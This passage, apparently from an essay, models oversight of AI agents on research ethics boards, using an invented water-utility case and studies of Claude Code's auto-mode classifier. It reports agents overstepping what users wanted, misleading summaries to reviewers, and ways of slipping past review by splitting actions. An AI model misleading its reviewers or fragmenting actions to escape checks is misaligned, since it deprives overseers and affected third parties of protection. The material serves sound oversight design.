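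Most of the improvement came from the additional information. Joining the steps may or may not have helped, because the plausible effect ranged from about 20 percentage points better than the log to 4 points worse. Where the violation depended on a chain of several steps, both groups approved 7 of 30 bad requests. With fuller information, the volunteers also approved fewer harmless requests, 85.8% with the joined statement compared with 91.7% with the ordinary prompt. They were looking for breaches of the user's own instructions, so the study concerns authorisation. But harm to third parties can also build up across steps, so a board would need the steps joined.

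Approving a plan solves part of this problem and saves reviewers from judging every step. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes Devin, a coding agent whose user approves a plan at the start and reviews the finished code before it joins the main project. A board could likewise approve the closure as a whole and require a named engineer to confirm, just before the crew cuts out the old valve, that the patients' arrangements are in place.

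An agent often cannot write a sensible plan until it has explored its environment. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) suggests authorising it in stages. The agent first explores within set limits, then writes a plan that stays within its existing permission if possible, and requests any expansion separately. The utility's agent could read maps and valve records without the board's review, and submit a file only when it proposed to close a valve.

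The plan also has to be specific, because one that said only *fix the valve with minimal disruption* would permit almost anything. In *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026), the approved document lists the objects the agent may change, the changes it may make and what must stay the same. For the utility, that could mean closing valves 12 and 14 for no more than 24 hours and leaving every other valve untouched. Sometimes the plan and the action are the same. If the plan is to delete the only copy of a hospital's records, the board has to judge the deletion itself.

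### When approval lapses

The board's approval of the Tuesday closure depends on facts that may change. On Monday a fourth patient might come home from hospital with a dialysis machine, or the crew might move the work to Thursday, when the clinic has no free places. The closure would then differ from the one the board approved.

In an insurance example from Bhadane and colleagues, an agent may pay claims below $5,000 without a senior colleague's review, and it approves one for $4,800. Before the payment goes out, a new estimate raises the loss to $7,200. Their proposed system records every fact an approval depended on, cancels the approval if any of those facts changes, and checks again immediately before the action. Unrelated events do not affect the approval. A cancelled approval stays cancelled even if the estimate returns to the old figure, because the change remains in the log.

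The researchers tried the system on 42 scripted cases, in which 15 approvals became invalid after they were given. The system stopped 14 of the actions in time and compensated for the effect of the other, which had already gone through. Some of the researchers work for a company that sells this kind of control, and the system they used for comparison was designed never to recheck an approval. The results show that the rule works as written, but they don't show how often approvals become invalid in a real business.

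*Approved Too Late* (2026) offers some evidence, from test environments, that verdicts can go out of date. For five test systems that adjust themselves, it compared the verdict on each proposed adjustment with the verdict on the same adjustment after a fixed delay. Between 5.3% and 48.4% of the verdicts had changed, depending on the system. A uniform expiry date would therefore suit some actions badly. Tying an approval to the facts behind it works better when those facts are known, and a time limit can serve as a backstop for changes that nobody records.

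If every small change cancelled an approval, the board would have to keep approving the same plan. The MRCT Center advises research boards to agree in advance on which changes to an AI system during a trial would trigger a new review. For the closure, the triggers might be a new date, a longer closure, a different set of valves or another patient. The list has to be complete, because a new patient would not cancel the approval if the file never recorded the number of patients.

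An agent's plan needs an exception for immediate hazards, like the one in the research rules but covering hazards to anyone. If a patient collapsed on Tuesday morning, the utility should reopen the main at once, provided the old valve was still in place. The exception would not cover extending the closure for the crew's convenience. The plan should also include a safe fallback in case approval lapses midway, since stopping work after the crew has removed the valve would prolong the danger.

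### Who wrote the file

The board learns about the case mainly from a document written by the agent or the utility, both of which are under review. Research ethics boards have the same weakness, because researchers write their own protocols, but an agent can produce a fluent, complete-looking file in seconds. Shi and DiFranzo point out that the system that acted may also generate the explanation and the confidence statement that justify its action.

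A file can mislead without containing a false statement. Bhadane and colleagues give an insurance example in which the agent summarises three separate exceptions to the company's guidelines as "one material issue" and recommends approval. They propose keeping the original facts in the record and storing the agent's summary separately, as a claim about those facts. Software can then check that the required facts are present, where they came from and whether the summary contradicts them. It cannot tell whether a consistent summary is a sound judgement, so a person decides that.

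Hossain and colleagues go further and never use the agent's own account as evidence. A separate recorder captures what the agent did and which files it drew on, and labels missing evidence as unknown instead of safe. In their tests the recorder and its checks caught 89.2% of 120 violations, so they missed about one in ten. (Whether an AI reviewer should see the agent's explanations at all is a related question, which belongs with the choice of reviewers.)

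Software logs do not record who is on dialysis. The utility's agent could truthfully write that it has notified every registered dialysis customer and still have missed the patient who came home on Monday, who may not have registered. The Maryland Department of Health tells home haemodialysis patients to contact their water company and register for priority when services are restored, which suggests that such lists depend on patients signing up. EPA tells utilities that they need to know where home dialysis units are and that dialysis centres will know, so the board should ask the centres directly. Research boards already have a limited version of this practice, since they must have written procedures for deciding which projects need verification from sources other than the investigators.

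Independent checks are much more useful for claims in the file than for what its author left out. The agent chose which alternatives to list. If it omitted the bypass pipe, every statement in the file could still be accurate, and the board would notice the gap only if a member knew enough about water mains to ask.

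## Matching the level of review to the risk of the action

It would be absurd to review the utility agent's request to read a valve map as closely as its request to close the water main. Research ethics boards face a similar problem, because a trial of a new heart drug needs more scrutiny than an anonymous survey about breakfast. The American rules sort studies into three levels of review.

### Exempt, expedited and full review

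Under Section 46.104 of the federal rules, some low-risk studies need no board review, including comparisons of ordinary teaching methods, taste tests of wholesome food and many anonymous surveys. A few other exemptions still require a limited board review, mostly of privacy (Code of Federal Regulations, 2020). A survey that records who gave which sensitive answer may need this limited review.

Section 46.110 allows expedited review, in which the board's chair, or one or more experienced members chosen by the chair, can review a study without a meeting. A new study qualifies if it involves no more than minimal risk and uses only procedures on a list that HHS publishes, such as drawing small amounts of blood from healthy adults. Minimal risk means roughly the risk of daily life or of a routine medical examination. According to the official text, reproduced by the commercial research ethics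 board Sabai (2026), a procedure's place on the list does not make it minimal risk. Drawing the same small amount of blood could be dangerous for someone with a clotting disorder.

The approval criteria are the same whichever procedure a board uses, according to a 2013 paper for an HHS advisory committee. Expedited review therefore uses fewer reviewers but applies the same standard.

An expedited reviewer may approve a study or require changes but may not refuse it. According to HHS guidance reproduced by MTSU, a university in Tennessee, a reviewer who is unwilling to approve a study refers it to the convened board. FindLaw's *Expedited review procedures for certain kinds of research* (2025) states that the board must keep all its members informed of studies approved this way, and that the head of the responsible agency may restrict or suspend a board's use of the procedure. Studies that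 are neither exempt nor eligible for expedited review go to a full meeting of the board.

### Sorting an agent's actions

Nobody appears to have published a mapping of these three levels onto AI agents' actions. A plausible mapping would use four features of an action: whether anyone can undo it, how bad its worst plausible harm is, how many third parties it could affect, and how uncertain its predicted effects are.

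*Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that an early irreversible action limits the corrections available later in the task, so its potential harm includes everything that follows from it. Cutting out the old valve in the water-main case is such an action. An agent may also proceed without recording what it did not know, which leaves people no obvious moment to intervene.

The worst harm to any one person should set the minimum level of review, and the number of people affected can raise it. A day without water would only inconvenience most of the 420 homes, while three patients could die. A $20 error on one water bill is trivial, but the same error on 40,000 bills takes $800,000 from people who each have little reason to complain.

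Uncertainty about the risk should also raise the level of review, never lower it. If the utility does not know whether anyone on a street uses a dialysis machine, the review board should assume that somebody does.

| Level | Kind of action | Invented example | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt | It affects only the principal, or anyone can undo it quickly and cheaply | Reading valve maps or drafting a repair schedule | Nobody in advance, though software keeps a log |
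| Expedited | Its effects are well understood, and money or a quick repair could put right any harm to a few third parties | A two-hour closure for 12 homes, after the utility has confirmed that nobody there needs water for medical treatment | One member of the review board |
| Full | It could cause serious or irreversible harm, reach many third parties, or have effects that nobody can forecast with confidence | The 24-hour closure for 420 homes | The convened review board |

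The research ethics rule that a single reviewer may not reject a study would need some adjustment for AI agents. It protects researchers from one member's prejudice but causes delays, which most studies can tolerate. An agent's principal might prefer a quick refusal to a week's wait, so a review board could let one member refuse a minor action and let the principal appeal to the full board. The rule that a single member may not approve anything above minimal risk should stay the same.

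The agent's principal should not decide which actions need review. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes an approval gate that sorts actions by reversibility and impact. It blocks forbidden actions, lets low-risk ones through and sends the rest to a person. One of the paper's examples is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which has five permission levels, from asking before any dangerous action to never asking. A user who turns off the gates accepts the risk to her own files but also removes a protection for anyone else the agent could harm. In research, HHS, not the researcher, writes the list of procedures eligible for expedited review. Someone with no stake in the agent's work would likewise need to write the list for agents.

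### Published rules for when an agent should stop and ask

In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a handbook for engineers, Roitman (2026) says that an agent should escalate if its predicted chance of success falls below a threshold, if the action is irreversible, or if the cost exceeds the amount it may spend on its own. Roitman's examples of irreversible actions are sending emails, deleting files and making purchases. *A2H* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents to contact people, uses similar conditions but replaces the spending limit with a test for whether the agent is stuck in a loop or has run out of steps.

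Suppose the utility's agent is 98% confident that the valve repair will succeed. The job costs $3,000, the agent's spending limit is $10,000, and the agent classes the closure as reversible because the crew can reopen the valves. Under Roitman's rule, the agent can cut off service to the three patients without asking anyone, but it must ask before emailing the foreman about parking, because sending an email is irreversible.

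The rule gives this result because success means completing the repair and cost means the utility's money. An engineer who thought of the patients could make the agent escalate by adding valve closures to the list of irreversible actions, but nothing in the rule prompts the engineer to think of them.

Surapani and colleagues propose three tiers of risk. Low-risk data reads proceed under narrow permissions and are logged. For medium-risk operations, the system that receives the request must check the authority of both the agent and the user. High-risk actions (external messages, permission changes, payments, deletions and software deployments) need fresh approval from the owner.

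They suggest judging an action's risk by five things: the type of action, the sensitivity of what it touches, whether untrusted content influenced the agent, how soundly authority was delegated to the agent, and whether the agent's behaviour is unusual. They count production infrastructure as sensitive, so their method, unlike Roitman's rule, would probably rate the valves as high-risk. That rating would still send the decision to the owner, here the utility.

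Neither scheme counts harm to third parties separately. Deleting the principal's photographs and deleting a stranger's might receive the same score, although the principal has the right to accept only the first loss.

Roitman's rule and *A2H* also rely on the agent's confidence in itself. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested this kind of confidence in eight language models. Each model predicted recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender had approved a loan or a guest had cancelled a hotel booking, and then chose whether to act on each prediction or escalate. The models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and test condition (66%).

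The models also differed in how reliable a prediction had to be before they would act on it. GPT-5-mini was as likely to act as to escalate when a prediction was about 53% reliable, while GPT-5-nano, from the same developer, reached that point at about 91%. A company that replaced one with the other could unknowingly change how often its agent escalated.

When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told GPT-5-mini that a wrong action was four times as bad as escalating, and let it reason for longer, its share of correct choices rose from 64.7% to 87.1%. After further training, another model, Qwen3.5-9B, scored close to 100% when the prompt included a figure for the prediction's accuracy and about 84% when it didn't.

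An agent trying something new will rarely have such a figure. The tests also used yes-or-no predictions and mostly small or older models, so current agents may judge themselves better. A review board would still be wise to estimate the chance of harm from records of similar past actions and to check the agent's own estimate.

### When a review is worth its cost

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also derive a threshold for escalation. If an agent acts, the expected loss is its chance of being wrong multiplied by the loss from an error. If it escalates, the loss is the value of a person's time. Escalating therefore has the lower expected loss when the agent's chance of being right is below 1 minus the ratio of the loss from escalating to the loss from an error. If an error causes four times the loss of escalating, the agent should escalate whenever it is less than 75% likely to be right.

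*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) models a junior agent that can pass its work to a senior agent, which can also be wrong. At the last step, the junior agent should escalate if its confidence is below the senior's reliability minus the ratio of the cost of escalating to the cost of an error. If escalating costs 5% as much as an error, the threshold is 95% for a perfect senior and 85% for one that is right 90% of the time. The junior agent should therefore escalate less often when its reviewer is less reliable.

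A test for a review board also has to include the cost of waiting and the cost of wrongly stopping a good action. It needs these quantities:

- p is the chance that the action would cause harm, and H is the size of that harm in money.
- d is the chance that the reviewer catches a harmful action.
- c is the cost of the review, w is the cost of each hour of waiting, and T is the number of hours.
- f is the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless actions that the reviewer stops, and B is the value lost each time.

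Without review, the expected harm is p × H. With review, some harmful actions still get through, which leaves an expected harm of p × (1 − d) × H. Review therefore prevents expected harm of p × d × H. Its costs are c for the reviewers, w × T for the wait and (1 − p) × f × B for false alarms. It pays when

p × d × H > c + w × T + (1 − p) × f × B

For this to be exact, H should be the harm minus any benefit that the same action would also have brought.

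The numbers in this example are invented. The planned closure has a 2% chance of causing a patient's death, which we count as a $5 million loss. The board catches 60% of harmful plans and stops 10% of harmless ones. Each harmless plan it stops costs the utility $50,000, mostly for rebooking the crew and living longer with a faulty valve. The review costs $2,000 and takes a day, and each hour of waiting costs $500.

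Now suppose the main has burst, and the agent wants to close the same valves to stop water pouring into the street. Each hour of waiting causes $40,000 in flood damage, and the other figures stay the same.

| | Planned closure, one-day review | Burst main, one-day review | Burst main, one-hour review | Burst main, one-hour review that catches only 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm prevented | $60,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $40,000 |
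| Reviewers' time | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Waiting | $12,000 | $960,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| False alarms | $4,900 | $4,900 | $4,900 | $4,900 |
| Total cost of review | $18,900 | $966,900 | $46,900 | $46,900 |
| Does review pay? | Yes | No | Yes | No |

A day's review is clearly worthwhile for the planned closure and clearly not for the burst main. A one-hour review of the burst is worthwhile if the reviewer remains as good as before, but not if haste cuts the chance of catching a harmful plan to 40%. The break-even point is about 47%. The example favors review in one respect, because it assumes that wrongly refusing to close a burst main costs $50,000, when the cost would be higher because the water would keep running. If that cost were $200,000, the one-hour review would cost $61,600 and no longer be worthwhile.

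The result also depends heavily on p, which an overconfident agent is likely to get wrong. The planned closure would be worth reviewing even if the chance of a death were only about 1 in 160. But if the agent put the chance at 0.5% when it was really 2%, review would appear to prevent $15,000 of expected harm at a cost of nearly $19,000, and the closure would go ahead without review.

### Harm to people who gain nothing

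The sum combines losses that fall on different people. In the planned closure, the patients face the danger, while the utility bears the losses from waiting and from most of the false alarms.

Suppose the utility wants the closure so that it can fill a property developer's ornamental lake by Friday, and each hour of delay costs it $3,000 in penalties. A day's wait now costs $72,000, which brings the total cost of review to $78,900, so by this test review is no longer worth its cost. The patients are in the same danger as before and gain nothing from the lake, yet they lose the protection of review because delay would cost the utility more.

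Adding up gains and losses makes sense when one person bears both, as when a traveler accepts an awkward flight time for a lower fare. It is also reasonable for a whole town when the burdens are small and widely shared, as with roadworks, because people who suffer from one closure benefit from the next and everybody is better off on average. It fails when the same patients bear the risk every time, or when the harm is a death, which no later benefit can make up for.

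One remedy is to leave the principal's own losses, like its gains, out of the sum whenever the possible harm to others is serious. The penalties for the lake would then not count, and the closure would go to review. The burst main would still be too urgent to wait a day, because the flood damage to other people's homes would still count. A review board could also list harms that always require full review, regardless of the sum. Surapani and colleagues make a similar point about permissions, insisting that a risk score must not replace fixed prohibitions.

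The test only shows whether to hold a review, and the board would still have to decide whether the closure is acceptable. A reviewer who catches 60% of harmful plans would reduce the expected harm from $100,000 to $40,000. A bypass pipe that reduced the chance of a death from 2% to 0.2% would cut the expected harm to $10,000 even if the reviewer caught nothing, so requiring the pipe could do more good than the board's power to refuse the closure.

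### Standing approval

A $2,000 review is not worth doing for an action that could do at most $200 of damage, and sending such cases to reviewers would overload them. A standing approval spreads the cost of one review over many actions. If the board spends $20,000 examining a type of small closure, and the utility carries out 500 of them in a year, the review costs $40 per closure and no closure has to wait for its own review.

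The approval would have to state its limits precisely enough for software to check them. For the utility, it might cover closures of up to two hours that affect no more than 20 homes, with 48 hours' notice, on streets where the dialysis centre has confirmed that day that it has no home patients. A closure that breached any of these limits would need its own review. Surapani and colleagues discuss similar pre-approved permission templates for common tasks, which are less flexible but have limits that are easier to verify. They also warn that if an AI model helps to write its own limits, somebody who manipulated the model could use it to widen its authority. The utility's agent could suggest a standing approval, but the board should write the limits itself.

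Research boards may use expedited review for minor changes to a study they have already approved. Oregon State University's *Expedited review* defines a minor change as one that makes no substantial difference to the level of risk, the research design or the number of subjects, and it sets a 10% limit on changes to the number of subjects. Under a similar rule, one member of a review board could raise the utility's limit from 20 homes to 22, but the full board would have to approve raising it to 60 or allowing six-hour closures.

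People stop looking at a standing approval once it is in place. Surapani and colleagues note that constant requests for renewed authority lead users to grant a broad permission and tell the software to remember it. Such a permission resembles a standing approval, but the principal gives it, often without limits, to stop the interruptions. They add that a call that was valid as the first step of a task may no longer be valid as the fiftieth. A standing approval should therefore expire after a set period or number of uses, and the utility should regularly report every closure made under it. The research rule that all board members must be told about expedited approvals similarly lets the rest of the board notice when the quick route has become too easy.

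### Emergencies

The FDA's rule 21 CFR 56.104(c) allows the emergency use of an unapproved drug or device without prior approval from a research board, provided the board receives a report within five working days. The exemption applies only when the patient's life is in danger, no standard treatment is acceptable, and there is too little time to obtain approval. Any later use at the same institution is subject to board review. The EU AI Act similarly lets police use live facial recognition in urgent cases without the prior authorisation they normally need.

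With the invented figures, the utility could wait about 80 minutes for a decision on the burst main before flood damage outweighed the benefit of review. If a duty reviewer can answer sooner than that, the agent should ask. Otherwise it should close the valves, alert the dialysis clinic at once and report to the board. This exception to prior review, like the one for immediate hazards during an approved closure, would cover only the steps that stop the danger.

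A principal has an incentive to call every rush an emergency. The emergency exception exists to protect people, so the utility's penalties for delays to the lake should not count, however large. Evidence of an emergency should also come from a source other than the agent's description. A sudden drop in pressure recorded by several sensors is much better evidence of a burst than the agent's statement that the situation is urgent.

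Five working days would be too long to wait for the report, since an agent could repeat a mistaken emergency action hundreds of times by then. Software can notify the board as soon as the valves close. The FDA's rule for later uses is a better model, because an event that has happened once is easier to foresee. A utility whose mains burst every winter should ask for standing approval to handle bursts before the cold weather, and have the clinic's telephone number and a plan for its patients ready.

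Review afterwards comes too late to help a patient who has died, but the board can use it to establish whether there really was an emergency and whether the agent did more than necessary. The board can then tighten the rules for future emergencies.

### Splitting one action into several

The break-even test can fail even when everyone uses it honestly. Suppose the agent replaces the 24-hour closure with six four-hour closures of the same street, each with one-sixth of the risk. Review would then prevent an expected $10,000 of harm per closure. If each closure needs its own $2,000 review and a day's wait, review costs about $14,800 per closure, even after the cost of a false alarm also falls to one-sixth. The test would therefore send none of the six to review, although it would send the single closure with the same total risk.

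A principal could split an action into smaller ones to escape review, but an agent might also do it without that aim because its planning software handles small jobs better. Roitman's spending limit has the same weakness, since an agent that may spend $10,000 without asking could make five payments of $9,000.

Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, explains that ordinary permission software misses dangerous sequences of actions because it judges each request separately, without considering what the agent did earlier. An agent may have permission to read a confidential file and to send messages outside the company, and the danger arises when it reads the file and then sends a message. Tallam proposes a system that tracks the session and can pause, narrow or escalate an action, as well as allow or block it. So far Tallam has measured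 only the core that applies the rules and has not tested the whole system on working agents.

Surapani and colleagues found the same gap when they compared ten families of security tools. None fully limited how much information an agent could accumulate across a task, and eight did not address the problem. Their concern is privacy, for example an assistant that learns something sensitive by combining a calendar, a location and a list of contacts. But a system that cannot track how small disclosures add up is also unlikely to do so for small harms.

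Cumulative limits are the natural solution. Huang and Zhou recommend several layers of limits on an agent, including caps on its budget and on how often it may call a service, because actions that are safe individually may be dangerous together. A cap on total spending would stop the $9,000 payments no matter how the agent divided them.

The utility would need a cap on harm as well as on money. A simple measure of harm is the number of homes without water multiplied by the hours the water is off. Each four-hour closure of the street comes to 1,680 home-hours. If the board allowed 2,000 home-hours per street in any 30 days, the first closure could go ahead under a standing approval, but the second would bring the total to 3,360 and so would go to the full board. The board would then see the six closures as one plan. A separate limit for each patient would also be sensible, because the street's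 total is a poor guide to how often the same person has missed treatment.

The count has to be kept for each street and utility, because a second agent would start again from zero if it were kept for each agent or session. A cumulative limit will sometimes catch legitimate work, such as a run of ordinary repairs after a hard winter, and the board would have to review those cases too. The limit also cannot detect harm that builds up across several principals. If the water utility, the electricity company and a road contractor each stay within their own limits, the same patient could still lose water on Monday, power on Wednesday and access to the clinic on Friday. Someone would need reports from all three to notice the combined harm.

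## Who could review: panels, professionals, judges and AI models

The break-even calculation for the water main assumed a reviewer who cost $2,000, took a day and caught 60% of harmful plans. Whether any reviewer comes close to those figures depends on who it is, because a mixed committee, an on-call engineer, a judge and an AI model have different expertise, work at different speeds and cost very different amounts.

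Reviewers also differ in legitimacy, meaning whether the people affected by a decision have good reason to accept the reviewer's right to make it. The sum leaves out legitimacy, but the three dialysis patients would still be right to care about it, because whoever approves the closure accepts a risk on their behalf.

### Panels with lay members

A panel modelled on a research ethics board combines knowledge that no single member has. For the water main, an engineer might notice that the file leaves out a bypass pipe, and a kidney nurse would know how long a patient can safely go without treatment. A local resident might remember that the same street lost its water twice last winter. Schuett and colleagues expect most AI ethics boards to need technical, ethical and legal expertise, and think that members from varied backgrounds are more likely to identify new risks.

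Lay members, who have no professional attachment to water mains, can also make the specialists explain in ordinary language why a risk is worth taking. An engineer can estimate the chance that a patient will die during the closure, but engineering doesn't settle how large a chance is worth taking for a new valve. However, one resident among ten specialists may simply defer to them, and nobody elected her to represent the other residents.

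Panels are expensive. Most of the boards that Schuett and colleagues examined have 10 to 20 members, and none of the outside boards seemed to require full-time work. Axon, the company that makes Taser stun guns, had a board of 11 that held two official meetings a year. It paid each member $5,000 a year plus $5,000 per meeting and travel. If everyone attended, the fees came to $165,000 a year, or $82,500 a meeting. To bring the cost down to $2,000 a case, a review board on those terms would have to decide about 41 cases at each meeting, or one every ten minutes in a seven-hour day.

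Panels are also slow to assemble. Schuett and colleagues suggest handing some decisions to small committees, which talk less and decide faster, though a committee of two loses most of the mix of members that justified having a panel. They also warn that a high quorum can prevent a board from adopting any decision and so bias it towards inaction. A company can usually carry on when its advisory board fails to decide, but an action that needs approval has to wait. For example, a review board that cannot find enough members at 3 a.m. has in effect refused to let a utility close a burst main.

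### Professionals on call

Hospitals keep doctors on call overnight and utilities keep engineers on call, and a review board could likewise keep a rota of qualified people who answer within minutes. The one-hour review of the burst main was worthwhile only if the reviewer caught at least about 47% of harmful plans. An engineer who has closed hundreds of valves is probably more likely to do that than a tired committee on a conference call.

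The cost per case depends on how many cases there are. Covering all 168 hours of a week takes at least five reviewers working 40 hours each. If each costs $150,000 a year, five cost $750,000. A review then costs about $205 with ten cases a day and over $14,000 with one case a week. A single town's utility would have too few cases to justify its own rota, but a hundred utilities could share one.

Professional reviewers may miss risks outside their field. A water engineer may correctly predict the pressure in every pipe but overlook the danger to dialysis patients once the water returns. The MRCT Center tells research boards to seek consultation when they meet complex or unfamiliar questions about AI. An on-call reviewer needs to do the same, which is harder when the caller wants an answer in ten minutes.

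Professional training also shapes what people worry about. Engineers learn to keep the network running and may give that goal more weight than a patient would. In their favour, they can lose a licence for a reckless decision, unlike a volunteer on a panel.

### Judges and independent authorities

European law already requires an outside body to approve individual uses of one kind of AI system, real-time remote biometric identification. In its most common form, the system compares the faces of people passing a camera with those in a database and identifies any matches. The EU AI Act prohibits the police from using it in public places, with three exceptions described in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The police may use it to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or to prevent a specific and imminent threat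 to life or a terrorist attack. They may also use it to find a suspect in certain crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Even for these purposes, Article 5(3) requires a judge or an independent administrative authority to authorise each use beforehand, and the decision binds the police. If police thought a kidnapper would take a child through a railway station this evening, they would ask a judge for permission, which would cover only a search of that station's cameras for the child's face until midnight.

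If the tip arrives ten minutes before the train leaves, the police can start without permission. According to the European Commission's *Recital 35*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, they must keep the use to the absolute minimum and request authorisation within 24 hours, explaining why they did not ask earlier. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data, including the results. The authority does not have to answer within those 24 hours.

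The Act requires the authority to weigh the harm that would follow if the police did not use the system against the consequences for everyone concerned if they did. For both, the wording reproduced by Prighter, a privacy compliance firm, lists the seriousness, probability and scale of the effects. Those are roughly the quantities in the break-even sum, except that nobody converts them into money.

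The police must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before they use it. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the assessment covers, among other things, the purpose and frequency of use, the groups affected, the specific risks to them, and the arrangements for human oversight. The police must register the system in an EU database and notify two regulators of each use. The law therefore requires a general assessment of the system and a decision on each use. A review board could likewise study an agent's capabilities once and then rule on each dangerous action.

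The arrangement also shows how difficult such a system is to set up. The exceptions take effect only when a member state passes a law that says which it will allow, for which crimes and with whose approval, so the protection may differ from country to country. The prohibition has applied only since February 2025, so a record of refusals has had little time to build up. It also covers police identification of people, not agents in general, so no judge has to approve an agent's closure of a water main. Nannini and colleagues note that the Act has no separate legal category for AI agents. Its rules depend on the field in which an agent works, the kind of action it takes and whose rights the action affects.

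Judges would have strengths as reviewers because the law created their office, they are used to refusing powerful people, and the public is used to obeying them. They are less obviously suited to assessing technical details, since few could tell whether a four-hour closure is long enough to change a valve. Court time is also scarce. It makes much more sense to use it for a request to search a crowd for a face, where the state is intruding on strangers' privacy, than for a request to cut off water to 12 homes for two hours.

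The remedy for a wrong decision also transfers badly. When an authority refuses approval after the fact, the police can delete the images, but the utility cannot undo a missed dialysis session.

### A second pair of eyes

A face identification system can produce false matches even when its use is permitted. Article 14(5) addresses this problem for remote biometric identification systems classed as high-risk under the Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the organisation using the system may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

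The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A false match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a deportation, so the second person's check may be missing where a mistake does the most harm. Even then, the European Commission's recital says that nobody should take a decision with adverse legal effects on a person solely because of the system's output.

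For an AI agent, two checkers would be most useful just before a step that nobody can undo, such as cutting out the old valve. How much the second checker helps depends on whether the two work independently. If they do, and each catches 60% of errors, at least one of them catches 84%, because both miss only 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If the second reads the first one's conclusion and agrees with it, the figure stays near 60%. A second checker also raises the number of false alarms. Two checkers who each wrongly object to 10% of sound plans will together stop up to 19% of them.

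### Who would speak for the people affected

None of these reviewers routinely hears from third parties. The panel reads the principal's file, the engineer takes a call from the principal's agent, and the judge receives a request from the police. The passengers in the station don't know that anyone has asked to scan their faces. Schuett and colleagues observe that AI companies are often detached from the people their systems affect most, many of whom are in historically marginalised communities. A utility's engineers may be just as detached from a patient who dialyses at home.

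When the people affected are few and reachable, it is best to ask them. Maria's sister does not need a representative, because an airline or a review board could message her. A list of affected groups, like the one in the European impact assessment, is useful but doesn't replace her reply.

Research law offers a precedent for representing people who cannot easily speak for themselves. When an American board reviews a study of prisoners, federal regulations require at least one member to be a prisoner or a prisoners' representative. A review board that regularly heard cases about water supplies could likewise reserve a seat for a dialysis patient. A reserved seat helps when the same kind of person is repeatedly at risk, but not when an agent's next action might affect a tenant, a pensioner in another country or somebody who shares a surname with its target.

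For such cases, a board could appoint an advocate whose only task is to make the strongest case for whoever might suffer. Courts already appoint guardians to speak for children. An advocate would add time and expense to every hearing and might miss what a real tenant would have said, but she would at least look for objections missing from the file.

The board could choose its on-call professionals differently with almost no extra effort. The obvious person to call about a water main is a water engineer, who serves the utility. If the board also called the dialysis clinic's duty nurse, or called the nurse first, one of the reviewers would be someone whose job is to look after the people in danger.

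### An AI model at the approval gate

In March 2026, Anthropic gave users of its coding agent, Claude Code, the option of having an AI model approve the agent's actions in their place. The model is a classifier that sorts actions into acceptable and dangerous ones. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the company added this option because users were accepting 93% of the agent's permission requests, and people who click "approve" all day stop reading the requests.

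Most of the agent's routine work never reaches the classifier. Ordinary software allows file searches and other actions that cannot change anything, as well as edits inside the user's project, which the user can inspect later. The classifier checks the rest, including operating system commands and requests to outside services.

The model reviews actions in two stages. The first is a quick filter that answers only yes or no, with instructions to lean towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the model reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in one session, the software stops the agent and asks the user. This resembles the levels of research review, except that the closer review is done by the same model rather than by more people.

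Anthropic made the unusual choice to show the classifier the user's messages and the commands the agent wants to run, but not the agent's own prose or the results from its tools. Withholding the prose makes the classifier judge what the agent does, since an agent might give a persuasive but false account of why an action is safe, for instance by claiming that the user has already agreed to it.

The engineers compared this design with others. When they showed the classifier everything, it did worse on a set of real mistakes. When they showed it only the commands, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. The chosen design also has a weakness: if the agent cancels a job by its number, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or made it up.

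That drawback would be much greater for a reviewer concerned with third parties. The utility's agent would learn from a database search that three homes on the street have dialysis machines, and Anthropic's classifier is never shown search results like that. A review board's model would therefore need the facts, preferably from the dialysis clinic, but would not need the agent's arguments about them.

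Anthropic measured misses and false alarms on three sets of actions: 10,000 ordinary actions by its own employees' agents, 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted (Anthropic calls this overeager behaviour), and 1,000 artificial attempts to send data where it should not go.

| | False alarms on 10,000 ordinary actions | Misses on 52 real overeager actions | Misses on 1,000 artificial data leaks |
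|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 17% miss rate matters most because it comes from actions that really happened. It represents about nine misses in 52 actions, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses the engineers examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to.

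The second stage cut false alarms to about a twentieth but let through more than twice as many dangerous actions. The company chose this trade-off, which may be sensible for a coding tool, since a false alarm interrupts the user and a miss usually damages the user's own work. When a miss harms strangers, however, they gain nothing from fewer interruptions and would prefer the stricter filter.

### The classifier against 1,053 people

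In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and small-team subscribers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) presents its evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which could not actually run, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

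The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the classifier stopped 937 (89%). Testers did worse as they got tired or bored, blocking about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate did not change.

These figures suggest that a person and a classifier together would do little better than the classifier alone. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, or about 5%, which is well below their overall rate. Adding a tester to the classifier would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. Perhaps the classifier missed the least conspicuous commands, which people would also tend to overlook.

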